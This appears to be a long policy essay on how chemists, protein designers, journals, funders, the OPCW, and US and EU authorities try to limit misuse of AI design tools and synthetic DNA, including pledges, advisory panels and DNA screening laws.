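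The guidelines apply to people who are trained in chemistry or who handle chemicals. They do not cover a programmer who has done neither, even one whose job is writing chemistry software.

In 2016 the American Chemical Society brought about 30 scientists from 18 countries to Kuala Lumpur, with money from the US State Department, to turn the Hague guidelines into a code that individual chemists could follow. The resulting *Global Chemists' Code of Ethics* calls for security around dual-use chemicals and the places that hold them. It also makes chemists responsible for assessing information before they release it. That could apply to model weights, but it appears in a passage on scientific publishing and does not specify what to look for. The code includes no duty to report misuse and no penalties. Neither the code nor the Hague guidelines mention software or AI.

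The omission may not matter much if chemists can apply general norms to new tools. In a brochure about the guidelines, OPCW (2025) points out that a code can support the ban on chemical weapons without mentioning them, and a code could likewise guide the use of AI without mentioning it. *Considering the Ethics of Large Machine Learning Models in the Chemical Sciences* (2025) applies scientific ethics and chemists' professional ethics to AI models. It concludes that general-purpose generative models are in many ways incompatible with ethical chemistry, and that models built for chemistry raise fewer problems. Many chemists use general-purpose models every day and presumably disagree. Someone worried mainly about weapons might be more concerned about certain specialised tools. General wording can accommodate all these views, but then it gives little support to a chemist who wants to refuse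 an instruction.

### What the chemical societies have added

The American Chemical Society's code for members, *The Chemical Professional's Code of Conduct* (last updated 2019), tells them to report suspected research misconduct but does not mention weapons, software or AI. It also tells them to protect their employers' confidential information, which could discourage a chemist from warning outsiders about an unreleased AI model. When the society's ethics committee reported on its work to the governing council in August 2026, the only AI project it listed was an evaluation of AI's implications for the classroom (American Chemical Society, 2026).

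The society also sells software through its CAS division, which runs a large database of chemical substances and reactions and offers a retrosynthesis planner. CAS's account of ethical AI describes encryption and access controls that protect data from misuse, which is a different problem from customers misusing the planner. The society has little power over chemists who are not members, but it can decide who may use its own software and for what.

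Britain's Royal Society of Chemistry has also concentrated on its own operations. Its *Guiding principles for artificial intelligence* cover how it uses AI and builds services for chemists. They commit the society to human oversight and to managing the risks of adopting AI, but they don't include a policy on weapons.

The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC), which sets the field's naming standards, went somewhat further in July 2025, when it launched eight principles of responsible chemistry. *Responsible Chemistry for a Changing World* (Garcia-Martinez, Mahaffy and colleagues, 2026) lists AI-driven discovery among the technologies that often advance faster than people can predict their consequences. The paper states that responsible innovation can mean deciding not to pursue or commercialise a line of research whose foreseeable harms outweigh its benefits. A chemist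 could cite that as a reason to withhold a model, although the paper's examples of this principle are industrial processes and refrigerants.

IUPAC's more detailed guidance on data mentions AI only in a discussion question about faulty data sets. IUPAC's *Guiding Principles of Responsible Chemistry* includes a more useful question about who should decide that sensitive data must stay closed, but leaves it for readers to discuss. Garcia-Martinez and colleagues acknowledge that such principles can fail to affect practice, and that social scientists were not directly involved in writing IUPAC's. A second project is now revising the principles, so IUPAC could still add something specific about dangerous models.

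### The protein designers' pledge

Protein designers, who use software to invent proteins not found in nature, have made much more specific promises. On 25 October 2023, a week before the British government's AI Safety Summit, the Institute for Protein Design at the University of Washington held its own summit in Seattle. Computational biologists, ethicists, science publishers and representatives of the White House science office attended, according to the institute's *Responsible AI in Protein Science*. The institute then joined an effort to write voluntary guidelines for the field.

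The resulting statement appeared on 8 March 2024 at a conference in Boston, with more than 90 signatures (Cosmic Log's *Scientists back AI principles for biomolecular design* (2024)). A week later it had 154, according to *A global commitment to the responsible development of AI tools* (2024), a notice to members of Rosetta Commons, a network of laboratories that share protein software. By 24 April 2025 it had 186, only 32 more after another thirteen months. The institute invites senior researchers to sign, so each signature may influence a whole laboratory, but the students who write much of the code have not promised anything.

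The pledge evidently reached some of the people it needed to. Its signatories include Noelia Ferruz and Ali Madani, who led work on ProtGPT2 and ProGen, the two models whose papers had shown no sign of attention to misuse.

*Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI* (2024) contains ten commitments. The table lists shortened versions, with an assessment of what an outsider could check.

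| Commitment | What an outsider could check |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Do research that benefits society, and avoid research likely to cause overall harm or enable misuse | Very little, since it depends on judgement |
| 2. Support preparation for disease outbreaks and other emergencies | Whether a group took part |
| 3. Buy DNA only from suppliers that screen orders | Purchase records, if the laboratory shares them |
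| 4. Help to improve DNA screening | Published research and joint tests |
| 5. Keep evaluating one's own software, and seek to reduce all meaningful risks | Whether a risk assessment accompanies a release |
| 6. Support better methods of evaluation | Published research |
| 7. Review the field's abilities and risks at regular, secure meetings | Whether the meetings happen, but not what people say there |
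| 8. Report concerning research practices | Almost nothing, since reports are usually confidential |
| 9. Communicate the benefits and risks of one's research | Whether papers and software releases discuss them |
| 10. Revise the commitments and share them with newcomers | Whether a revised text appears |

Each commitment comes with suggestions for carrying it out, and signatories may choose whatever is "appropriate for them". The suggestions for the fifth commitment, the most important for releases, include checking a system before release, resolving any meaningful risks and limiting the release if some remain. But developers check their own systems and decide which risks are meaningful. The statement names nobody to receive complaints about a signatory and sets no penalty for breaking a commitment, not even removal from the list.

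The signatories also hold that decisions about release should start from a principle of openness, and believe that the benefits of sharing methods "strongly outweigh potential risks". They warn against overstating risks to justify limits on open science, but not against understating them. In practice, this puts the burden of proof on anyone who wants to hold a model back. That is a defensible default for most protein tools, which help many researchers and pose little danger, but it suits the rare dangerous tool badly because releasing the weights is irreversible.

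The signatories rely heavily on DNA manufacture as a safeguard, since a designed protein can do no harm until somebody makes it. Their promise to buy only from suppliers that screen orders is the most precise of the ten they make, and a laboratory can keep it by changing its list of approved suppliers. The promise does not bind strangers who download the signatories' tools, so its main effect is to shift business towards suppliers that spend money on screening. The statement's separate list of supporters includes Emily Leproust of Twist Bioscience, a DNA maker that screens its orders and stands to benefit. That self-interest may help sustain the promise, as with chemical companies and the weapons ban.

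Protein designers continued to discuss safety at meetings in Washington and Copenhagen in 2024 and answered a survey. Rosetta Commons (2025) used the results to respond to a US government request for information about chemical and biological models. In January 2025, Rosetta Commons, the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which funds vaccine research, and other groups held a public event (Rosetta Commons, *Biodesign in Focus*, 2025). A workshop for specialists in design and policy followed the next day.

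Rivera, Hanke and colleagues (2025), in *Responsible Biodesign Workshop*, drew on the workshop's discussion to recommend actions for scientists, policy staff and funders, including making DNA screening work against AI-designed sequences and assessing the risks and benefits of particular design abilities. The workshop is the kind of meeting that the seventh commitment calls for, and it included people who could fund the work, but its recommendations are voluntary.

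### Has the pledge changed what developers release?

Few biological AI tools have safeguards. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI models, examined about 375 biological models in early 2025 and found that roughly 3% had any. Later that year, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, and RAND Europe assessed 57 leading biological tools and judged that 13 had high potential for misuse, including eight that were fully open.

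The 3% figure is a poor measure of the pledge's effect, because many of the models came out before it. Many also probably need no safeguard, such as those that predict how well an enzyme tolerates heat. The 13 high-risk tools are more worrying, because the signatories' own principles would support limiting access to them. But neither survey compared signatories with other developers, so they cannot show whether signing made a difference.

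The evidence from individual cases is mixed. Brian Hie and Patrick Hsu, who signed the pledge, helped develop Evo 2, whose training data excluded viruses that infect humans. This appears to comply with the fifth commitment, but the team had made the same choice for the first Evo model, which it announced shortly before the pledge appeared. The Seattle summit may have influenced them, or they may have signed because they already agreed. EvolutionaryScale, some of whose scientists signed the pledge, removed viral and toxin data before training the open version of its protein model ESM3.

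Regina Barzilay and Tommi Jaakkola of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology also signed. Later in 2024 their group released Boltz-1, a model that predicts the structures of proteins and other molecules, with its weights and a licence that permits almost any use. This does not necessarily break the pledge, because the developers could reasonably have decided that predicting structures added no meaningful risk. But if a filtered model and an unrestricted one can both comply, outsiders cannot tell who kept the pledge by counting safeguards. They would need to read each team's risk assessment, which the pledge does not require teams to publish.

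A fair comparison of signatories and non-signatories would also need many tools. If 3% of non-signatories' tools had safeguards and signing raised the rate to 10%, researchers would need about 190 tools from each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Even then, part of the difference would arise because careful developers are more likely to sign. A better study would follow the same laboratories before and after they signed and compare them with similar laboratories that did not sign.

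### A first step or a substitute?

The legal scholar Doni Bloomfield and colleagues argued in *AI and biosecurity* (2024) that developers' voluntary assessments are necessary but insufficient. They wanted governments to require evaluations of the most advanced biological models and to impose safety measures where the results justified them. A pledge binds only those who sign it, and the developers most likely to be careless have the least reason to sign. Even conscientious signatories compete for publications and funding, and some of the Swiss scientists had said in their discussions that competition in research discourages people from volunteering information about risks.

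Supporters of pledges can accept all of this and reply that voluntary promises make binding rules easier to introduce later. Tom Inglesby and Anita Cicero of Johns Hopkins University, two of Bloomfield's co-authors, are listed as supporters of the pledge. The biologists' voluntary pause in 1974 led within two years to conditions on federal grants. A pledge can also show which promises are practical enough to become rules. An official could copy the commitment on buying DNA into a grant agreement almost word for word, but the commitment to benefit society would be useless there.

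The US government adopted a rule much like the DNA commitment, but not because of the pledge. A presidential order of October 2023, issued more than four months before the pledge, called for a framework under which federally funded researchers would buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen. The requirement was due to begin in late April 2025, but early in May a new executive order directed officials to revise or replace the framework. The signatories' promise did not depend on the government's timetable, so it still applied while the official rule was in doubt.

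A pledge could also delay regulation by reassuring officials that scientists have the problem under control. The protein designers have not obviously used theirs this way. The Institute for Protein Design now advocates screening and logging every synthesised DNA sequence, which would affect far more people than the signatories. However, the pledge's strong preference for openness could easily become an argument against rules on releasing software.

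### Journals and funders as enforcers

If a profession cannot punish its members, journals may be able to refuse their papers. The pledge suggests that journals could require authors to buy DNA from suppliers that screen orders. The American Chemical Society's journals already require authors to disclose their use of AI tools, according to *American Chemical Society AI Guidelines* (2026), a summary by Enago, a company that sells editing services. The Royal Society of Chemistry's journals have a similar rule. These policies cover how authors prepared a paper, but with little extra work editors could also ask how somebody might misuse a model that the paper describes.

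Journals usually push authors to share code and data so that other scientists can check their results. In May 2024 Nature published a paper on AlphaFold 3, Google DeepMind's successor to AlphaFold 2, without the code. More than 1,000 researchers signed a letter of protest, mostly out of concern that nobody could reproduce the work. Google DeepMind released the code that November and let academics apply for the weights. An editor who withholds a model for safety will probably face similar complaints, and will have to explain how reviewers can test the claims.

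In October 2025, Science published a study by Microsoft researchers and others on whether AI-redesigned toxins could escape DNA screening. The paper is public, but the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a non-profit organisation, holds the sensitive data and code and vets people who ask for them. The work is a good example of the pledge's fourth commitment, and two of the researchers, Bruce Wittmann and Eric Horvitz, had signed the pledge, but the study began in 2023, before the pledge existed. The arrangement lets researchers get full credit without full disclosure, much as the physicists' scheme did in 1940. It also needs an organisation with the staff and money to judge requests for years.

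The US National Academies held a workshop in April 2025 on how to share computational biology research, including work that could help someone make a dangerous biological agent. Authors can now post their work without going through an editor, but a journal can still influence them if they know in advance that releasing work without a risk assessment will count against them. This would work best if the main journals adopted the same rule, because authors could otherwise submit elsewhere. The workshop could not impose such a rule because the National Academies use these meetings to air views, not to issue recommendations.

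Funders can act sooner because they approve projects before the work begins. A few of the Swiss scientists wanted funders to ask applicants for more critical self-assessment, and suggested extra money for projects that study security risks. A small group that has to test a model for misuse will take the time from its research unless the testing is funded.

The Center for Computer Assisted Synthesis (C-CAS), a university research centre that develops AI for chemistry, has turned a general principle into a routine check. Under its *Responsible AI Policy*, every project team must answer questions about deliberate and accidental misuse in its twice-yearly reports. The director and staff read the answers and send any concerns to a group of faculty members, who can recommend stopping the work, changing its scope or not releasing a model openly. The centre's executive committee decides whether to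 act on those recommendations.

This is much closer to real authority than anything in the chemists' codes. The reviewers understand the chemistry, and the committee has power over the project. But the reviewers are judging their own colleagues, and the centre benefits when its models become widely used. A team could also finish and publish a model in the six months between reports, so the centre would do better to require answers before each release.

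## How do specialists take part in treaties and government rules?

Specialists usually contribute to treaties and government rules as advisers, although some answer public consultations and a few fill posts that a law or agreement reserves for outsiders. These rules apply more widely than a research centre's own decisions. A centre such as C-CAS can stop its own projects but not anyone else's, while governments can set rules for everyone in their territory and treaties can commit many governments to similar rules.

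### How advice reaches the OPCW's member states

Povoden (2024), in *Statement by Mr Günter Povoden, Chairperson of the OPCW Scientific Advisory Board*, calls the Chemical Weapons Convention the only disarmament treaty with scientific advice built into its provisions. The Scientific Advisory Board advises the OPCW's Director-General, who can give specialised advice to the member states. He can also set up a temporary working group under the Board to study one subject, and in July 2024 he announced one on AI.

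The group had 15 members from 14 countries, according to its report for the OPCW. They came from the Board, universities, and the technology and chemical industries. Its mandate covered 2025. It met in The Hague, then Shanghai and The Hague again, and held regular online meetings in between. Members heard 26 presentations: 13 from invited experts, 10 from members and 3 from OPCW staff, who explained what inspectors need and what limits their work. The European Union and the United States helped pay for the group, and China hosted the Shanghai meeting.

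The group published its report in March 2026, but that did not make it official advice. The Board has to adopt such a report, the Director-General has to endorse it, and the member states then decide what to do. In OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), the Director-General said the report had not yet been adopted or endorsed. He had released it early so that the Council, the 41 states that oversee the organisation between its annual conferences, could begin discussing it. The Board's next session was due on 5–8 May 2026, according to OPCW's *Summary of the Third Meeting of the Scientific Advisory Board's Temporary Working Group* (2025). The Director-General normally replies to the Board in writing, and OPCW (2025) contains his reply to its April 2025 session.

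The OPCW consulted the working group's experts but can decline their advice, and only some of the people in this chain can put it into practice. The Director-General can assign staff to a task if the budget allows. Member states control the budget, and only a national government can require a software company to do anything. The working group had none of these powers and did not seek them. In *Temporary Working Group on Artificial Intelligence*, a set of slides about the group's work, Hotchkiss and Mousannif explain that it assessed AI from a purely scientific and technical perspective and left political considerations to the Director-General and the member states.

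Half of the group's 16 recommendations are about the OPCW's own use of AI. They include hiring data scientists, training inspectors in virtual reality and using AI to process the declarations that countries submit under the treaty. Only the last recommendation is for member states to act alongside the organisation, by pairing countries advanced in AI with countries newer to it. None of the 16 is addressed to AI developers or software vendors, over whom the OPCW has no authority.

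Governments would not have to amend the treaty to ban a poison designed by AI. In the same statement to the Council, the Director-General discussed epibatidine, a frog toxin that chemists can also make in a laboratory. Five European governments had concluded that it was used to kill the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny. He explained that any toxic chemical used to kill or harm people counts as a chemical weapon, whatever its origin or method of production. That definition covers molecules nobody has thought of yet, but the treaty has no equivalent rules for the software that designs them. OPCW inspectors, who visit chemical plants, do not inspect software companies.

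### Vendors, journals and signs of misuse

Three of the recommendations directly concern AI tools that other people build. The fourth recommendation is that OPCW staff should keep an up-to-date list of vendors of AI synthesis-planning tools, with special attention to tools that the public can use without verification. The OPCW would then try to make vendors aware of the risks and encourage them to manage their tools more actively.

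This would cost little and could reach people who have never considered misuse. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals did not think about it until a Swiss weapons laboratory contacted the company, and other software makers may not have thought about it either. But vendors can ignore the OPCW's advice. Chemical companies helped to shape the Convention partly because inspectors were going to enter their factories, whereas makers of retrosynthesis tools face no inspections. The recommendation also leaves open whether the list would be public. A public list of tools that don't check their users would help customers and funders to put pressure on vendors, but it would also help a would-be poisoner find those tools.

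The fifth recommendation is to form partnerships with chemists, AI developers, publishers and journals, so that AI developers and chemists talk to arms control experts. Its stated aim is to raise awareness. A partnership with journals could achieve more, because editors can require authors to assess, before publication, how their work could be misused. The OPCW could supply the questions for editors to ask, so that each journal doesn't have to write its own.

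Under the sixth recommendation, the OPCW would develop a list of signs that someone is misusing AI, for national authorities to use. The group suggests four:

- acquiring or making scheduled or toxic chemicals, or new relatives of them, without a legitimate reason (scheduled chemicals are those the treaty lists for special controls)
- unusual patterns of queries on synthesis platforms
- sending sensitive queries through anonymised connections to a model
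- rapid prototyping of new ingredients or intermediates

Each of these warning signs has innocent explanations, and since attackers are rare, most alarms will be false. Suppose one user in 100,000 is planning an attack, and a warning sign flags 90% of attackers and 1% of honest users. Among 100,000 users, it would flag about 1,000 honest people and probably the attacker, so fewer than one alarm in a thousand would be correct. If the authorities acted only when a second, independent and equally accurate sign also appeared, they would wrongly suspect about ten people, but the chance of catching the attacker would fall from 90% to 81%.

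Combining signs is therefore very useful, but hard to arrange. The company that hosts a synthesis planner sees the queries and a chemical supplier sees the orders, so someone would need the legal right to compare the two. Chemists would also have to decide what counts as unusual, because a query about an organophosphate (the chemical family that includes nerve agents) is routine for someone who designs pesticides. The group suggests developing the list of signs in workshops with experts from member states, which seems a sensible way to find out which signs also appear in honest chemists' everyday work.

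### The response from member states

The first formal discussion took place in March, within days of publication. OPCW's *Report of the 111th Session of the Executive Council* (2026) records a staff briefing on the group's work and statements from 18 delegations, but no decision on the recommendations.

In the *Statement of the European Union*, Attas (2026) welcomed the report, asked for outside experts and civil society to stay involved, and offered continued EU funding. India (2026) was more cautious. It took note of the recommendations and wanted member states to examine them together, with attention to cost, data security, human oversight and the effect on the priorities of OPCW staff. It also asked for wider discussion about adding AI ethics to the organisation's teaching.

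India also promoted a voluntary scheme to make AI easier to adopt, and said that lower technical barriers would help every member state benefit from advances in science. The Convention bans chemical weapons but also protects peaceful uses of chemistry, which many governments care about at least as much. Those governments might oppose checks on customers of synthesis software if chemists in poorer countries found the checks harder to pass. The working group's proposals for training and pairing countries are much easier to agree on.

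Some training of this kind is already happening. Zhou (2026), in *我国将打造更多禁化武履约领域人工智能公共产品*, an article for China's state news agency, describes a four-day course in Hangzhou on AI and chemical safety and security. The course had 15 expert teachers and nearly 50 trainees from 31 countries, and it included a tabletop exercise. It resembles the group's fifteenth recommendation, on building skills in member states, but it was the second course of its kind, so China was probably not acting on the group's report.

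So far there is little public evidence of the vendor list or the agreed warning signs. The more expensive recommendations may become hard to fund. The United States, which had helped fund the working group, has halted funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons, according to Koblentz (2026) in *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

The process is also slow compared with AI development. The group's report appeared 20 months after the Director-General announced the group, and OpenAI's o3 was released and superseded during that time. The group recognised this problem and made continued monitoring its first recommendation. A permanent board can at least return to the subject without starting over, and the OPCW's Board had been following relevant developments since 2012.

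People outside the Board and its groups have a weaker way to take part. Non-governmental organisations can address the treaty's annual conference, but delegates do not have to respond. The AiXist Consortium (2025), which works on AI and existential risks, gave one such address.

### Biology has no comparable board

The Biological Weapons Convention has no such advisory body. In February 2024, the InterAcademy Partnership (IAP), a global network of science academies, ran a trial of one in Trieste, Italy, in coordination with the US National Academies. According to the IAP, 38 technical experts from 32 countries spent two days on how AI might affect biosecurity and cooperation under the treaty. They produced the kind of report that a science adviser to the treaty might write, and stressed that AI trends need continuous review. A companion report described the procedure.

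The trial suggested that a varied group of experts can produce useful advice quickly. Getting governments to agree on who appoints the experts and who receives their advice is harder, and the trial could not test that. Member states agreed in 2022 to work on a permanent mechanism, but their working group decides by consensus, so one government can block a proposal. Suggested designs range from a small expert committee to an open meeting that any member state can join.

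Lopez Conte (2026), in *UNIDIR advances dialogue on science and technology for the Biological Weapons Convention*, reports that the UN Institute for Disarmament Research has held preparatory discussions on scientific advice and practical tools for the convention. But in December 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the states' working group that the treaty still had no permanent body to assess scientific developments and no means of verifying compliance (*UN chief warns against spread of AI-enhanced biological weapons*, The Brussels Times, 2026).

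The lack of verification limits what a biological advisory board could achieve. The OPCW has inspectors and several hundred staff who can act on at least some advice without waiting for a vote. The biological treaty has only a small support unit in Geneva, so most of a new board's recommendations would depend on national governments. It would still give biologists a recognised place to send warnings, and give smaller countries assessments they could not easily produce themselves.

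The gap is narrower for toxins than for germs because the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention both cover poisons that living things produce. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists two of them, ricin and saxitoxin, among its most strictly controlled substances. The OPCW's advisers can therefore consider an AI tool that designs protein toxins, but a tool that designs viruses is outside their remit.

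### Protein designers answer a government's questions

Specialists who have no seat on an advisory body can respond when a government asks for comments. In the autumn of 2024, the US AI Safety Institute, then part of NIST, published questions about the safety of AI models for chemistry and biology, and anyone could reply. This request was less formal than the 2015 consultation on intrusion software, because the institute had not drafted a rule and had no duty to explain which comments it accepted.

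Curtis, Johnson and colleagues (2024) wrote *Response to NIST Request for Information (RFI) on Safety Considerations* with the help of the Rosetta Commons network. They gathered views at a round-table discussion in August and a workshop in Copenhagen in November, ran a survey, and invited respondents to review a draft. Jeffrey Gray, the director of Rosetta Commons, endorsed the response, but it was not an official position of the network.

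One of its main arguments is that refusal tests work poorly for biological design tools. Testers often judge a language model by whether it refuses dangerous requests, which works partly because a request's wording can reveal its purpose. Users of design tools enter protein sequences or the positions of atoms, which can leave the purpose unclear. Someone who asks how tightly a viral protein binds to ACE2, the molecule on human cells that the COVID-19 virus attaches to, may be looking for a dangerous variant or for a treatment. The response adds that a structure predictor that withholds some structures is failing at its scientific task.

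That argument is strong for a model that people download but weaker for one that runs on a server, because a server can block specific proteins without knowing anyone's motives. According to the response, Google DeepMind's AlphaFold Server blocks a small number of viral sequences. Such a filter also stops honest vaccine researchers, and someone could evade it by altering the sequence. Refusal tests can show how well the filter works, but not what the underlying model can do.

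The response also criticises thresholds based on the computation used in training. President Biden's 2023 order required reports from developers who used more than 10²³ operations to train a model mainly on biological sequences. But GEMME, one of the best tools for predicting how mutations affect viral proteins, trains in minutes on an ordinary laptop. A laptop that performs a trillion operations a second carries out 6 × 10¹⁴ operations in ten minutes, less than a hundred-millionth of the threshold. Curtis and colleagues also cite research in which medium-sized protein models matched or beat much larger ones, particularly when data was limited.

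A threshold could still be a useful first filter for the largest models. The largest version of ESM3 took about 10²⁴ operations to train, which put it above the threshold. The response acknowledges that some researchers consider computation an imperfect but workable proxy for risk in general-purpose models. The laptop example is strongest as an argument against treating everything below the threshold as safe.

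Like Pannu and colleagues, Curtis and colleagues wanted tests to focus on the most harmful abilities. They also wanted evaluators to compare each new tool with what people could already do by other means. They described four teams that had assessed their own biological models. As far as they could tell, all four had begun after training, and none had decided in advance what result would make them act. In their response, Curtis and colleagues asked the government to help researchers consider misuse while still planning a model.

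Its assessment of language models is out of date. It judged them unlikely to help a knowledgeable or determined attacker much, citing a test in which GPT-4 mostly repeated existing tutorials for Rosetta's software and made mistakes. By 2026, general-purpose models were far better at laboratory troubleshooting and at running other software.

### What the community survey found

Between 48 and 54 people answered each of the survey's closed questions. The organisers of the Copenhagen conference showed a link on an auditorium screen, then posted the survey in the network's online workspace. About 75% of the responses came in during the conference, and most respondents were from Europe.

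Roughly half of respondents had seen at least one published article whose safety or security implications concerned them. A majority were at least moderately familiar with biosecurity and felt confident in their ability to judge the risks of their own work. Their opinions varied widely on whether safety or security concerns sometimes justify limiting access to protein design tools, but most did not find the reasons developers had given for such limits credible.

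As background to that distrust, the response notes that Google DeepMind had withheld the weights of AlphaMissense, a tool that predicts the effects of mutations, to prevent unsafe uses. Some researchers suspected that safety was not the only reason, and others thought companies had used biosecurity as a pretext to protect commercial interests. A developer who has a real safety reason for withholding weights may now face the same suspicion. Publishing the risk assessment, or letting an outside reviewer confirm that one exists, could help.

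The respondents' confidence in their own judgement deserves some caution. When the survey asked how they had evaluated biosecurity in their work, some described checking individual proteins for toxicity or similar hazards, but nobody gave an example of assessing an AI model. Curtis and colleagues point out that many respondents may have only used the tools and had no reason to assess them. But the drug designers behind the 2021 experiment were developers, and they had also overlooked misuse.

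The survey had only 54 respondents. If half of a random sample that size gave a particular answer, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 37% to 63%. The uncertainty here is larger because people chose whether to respond. The survey is good evidence that protein designers disagree about restrictions, but poor evidence of how many hold each view, especially outside Europe.

### Did the comment change anything?

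There is little sign that the response affected government policy. The threshold it criticised disappeared seven weeks later, but only because President Trump revoked Biden's entire order on his first day back in office. In June 2025 the government renamed the institute and gave it new priorities. No official appears to have credited the response with any decision, though officials can use such comments without saying so.

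The work behind the response had clearer effects within the field. In an account published by Rosetta Commons (2025), Samuel Curtis writes that the fellowship that produced the response also led to the workshop on responsible design in January 2025. He and Gray wrote teaching material on biosecurity that became part of undergraduate and graduate courses in protein design at Johns Hopkins University. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (2025), a later white paper from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium (EBRC), also argues that limits on these tools should be proportionate and take account of the research they would hinder.

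Public comment is open to everyone, but it favours people who are paid to do it. Curtis and colleagues acknowledge that researchers often lack the time, money or incentive to work on policy, and that non-profit organisations may not represent them well when they fill the gap. Their own response depended on a policy researcher whose fellowship was funded by Sentinel Bio, a biosecurity funder, and by licensing income from Rosetta Commons, a network of more than 100 laboratories. Many chemists who write small open-source tools belong to no such network. Curtis and colleagues recommended paid advisory posts, policy fellowships for scientists, and large surveys combined with detailed interviews.

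### Reserved places in EU, UN and US arrangements

The European Union gives outside specialists a firmer role than they have in a consultation. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, and a code of practice published in July 2025 explains how they can comply. Signing the code is voluntary, but the legal duties apply either way. The code's safety chapter requires signatories to assess risks including those from chemical and biological weapons.

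Signatories also have to let qualified, independent outside evaluators test their models for these risks, with two exceptions. A company can skip the outside test if the model is similar to, or safer than, one already shown to be safe enough, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none, for example after a public call lasting 20 working days. The second exception could matter for chemistry, where few people have experience of both laboratory work and AI testing. The company still chooses the evaluators and decides whether to release the model, but it can no longer skip outside testing without giving the EU's AI Office a reason.

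The AI Act also provides for a scientific panel of independent experts, which can send the AI Office a formal alert if it suspects that a model poses a concrete risk in Europe. The European Commission may then demand information, evaluate the model and, in serious cases, require the company to restrict or withdraw it. The panel cannot force the Commission to act, but it can report a danger without waiting for the developer to ask. The OPCW's advisers have no similar right to trigger an investigation of an AI model.

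These arrangements mostly do not cover specialised tools. The Commission's guidelines normally treat a model as general-purpose only if it can generate language, or images or video from text. A program that produces only protein sequences or synthesis routes would usually fall outside that definition, even if a biologist or chemist thought it more dangerous than a chatbot.

The United Nations has a broader panel with less power, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in August 2025. Its 40 members serve in a personal capacity. The panel reviews evidence about AI for governments and publishes an annual summary that is not supposed to prescribe policy. Its mandate covers only non-military matters, so it is unclear how far it could examine weapons. Chemists and biologists could still use it to bring evidence about civilian tools to countries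 with few AI experts.

In the United States, voluntary commitments that companies signed with President Trump in September 2026 provide for outside auditors. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before anyone has settled what they should check.

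An auditor can confirm that a company followed its own procedures without knowing any chemistry, but judging whether those procedures would stop someone from making a nerve agent requires a chemist. If the standards require only confirmation that procedures were followed, accounting and security firms could do all the auditing, and the companies would meet their commitment without consulting any chemists or biologists.

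## How do specialists control access to tools and materials?

To hurt anyone with a design from an AI tool, a person has to obtain materials, find equipment and get the experiment to work, and will usually have to deal with a business or laboratory that can ask questions. A DNA supplier, for example, can refuse an order the same day, without waiting for a treaty, a new law or an auditor's report. AI developers can't withhold a design once it has left their servers.

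The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo struggled with these steps despite having trained chemists, millions of dollars and its own factory. Chemists had known the structure of sarin, a nerve agent, for decades when the cult set out to make it in the early 1990s. The factory never worked properly, and the sarin that members released on the Tokyo underground in 1995 was impure, though it still killed more than a dozen people. The cult had bought ingredients through companies it controlled, so the sellers probably saw nothing unusual.

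Biology offers a better place to check, which is when someone tries to obtain synthetic DNA. Christine Wormuth, who heads the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit in Washington, describes this as the point "where digital ideas become physical reality." She also wants safeguards at earlier stages, including managed access to AI tools.

### Checking orders for DNA

Biologists who need a gene often enter its sequence on a supplier's website and receive the DNA by post. Some now print DNA in their own laboratories with a benchtop machine. Synthesis screening means comparing each sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and checking whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want it. US health department guidance, ASPR's *Synthetic Nucleic Acid Screening*, recommends that suppliers verify every recipient of a "sequence of concern", meaning one linked to a dangerous organism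 or toxin, and that everyone involved keep records when such DNA is transferred.

Software makes the comparison, but a biologist has to interpret the result. The bacterium that causes anthrax shares many ordinary genes with harmless soil bacteria, so a close match may not indicate a threat. Someone who knows these organisms can tell a gene for digesting sugar from a gene for a toxin, and can question the customer about the toxin gene. Without that knowledge, a supplier would either delay many legitimate orders or start ignoring the software's warnings.

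For years, companies did all this voluntarily. Leading suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium in 2009 and agreed on a common protocol, according to The Scientist's *Biotechs Bolster Biosecurity to Safeguard the Future of Nucleic Acid Sequencing*. *Creating Enforceable Biosecurity Standards for Nucleic Acid Providers* (2026) summarises work by Jacob Beal and Tessa Alexanian, who point out that under this voluntary system, companies that skip the checks can undercut the careful ones on price and speed.

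A California law of 30 September 2026 turns the federal recommendations in OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) into duties for suppliers (GovBuddy, *AB 1864*, 2026). On 5 November 2026, the White House replaced that framework with a stricter policy for researchers who receive federal money (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*).

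| | California law | Federal policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whom it reaches | Anyone who makes synthetic DNA or benchtop machines in California, or sells them to customers there | Recipients of federal life-science funding, and the suppliers that want their business |
| What it requires | Following the 2024 framework | Buying only from certified suppliers, which screen orders, verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years |
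| How anyone knows | Suppliers post their own statements of compliance | The standards agency NIST tests the screening software and the suppliers |
| Penalty | Up to $5,000 a day | Loss of funding, and up to five years without eligibility for more |

The federal policy and California's law each cover something the other misses. A Texas company that spends its own money can still buy from a Texas supplier that does no screening. That supplier would be breaking the law in California, but the state relies on suppliers to describe their own conduct. Legislators also tied California's law to the September 2024 text, so it will not keep up with NIST's standards unless they amend it. The federal policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and a later president could revise it.

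Biologists welcomed the federal policy with reservations. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese account of a report in Science, describes three of their responses. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do its part. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder, though he found some key wording vague. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out that people can alter DNA without ordering it from scratch, and also wanted more spending on vaccines and hospitals.

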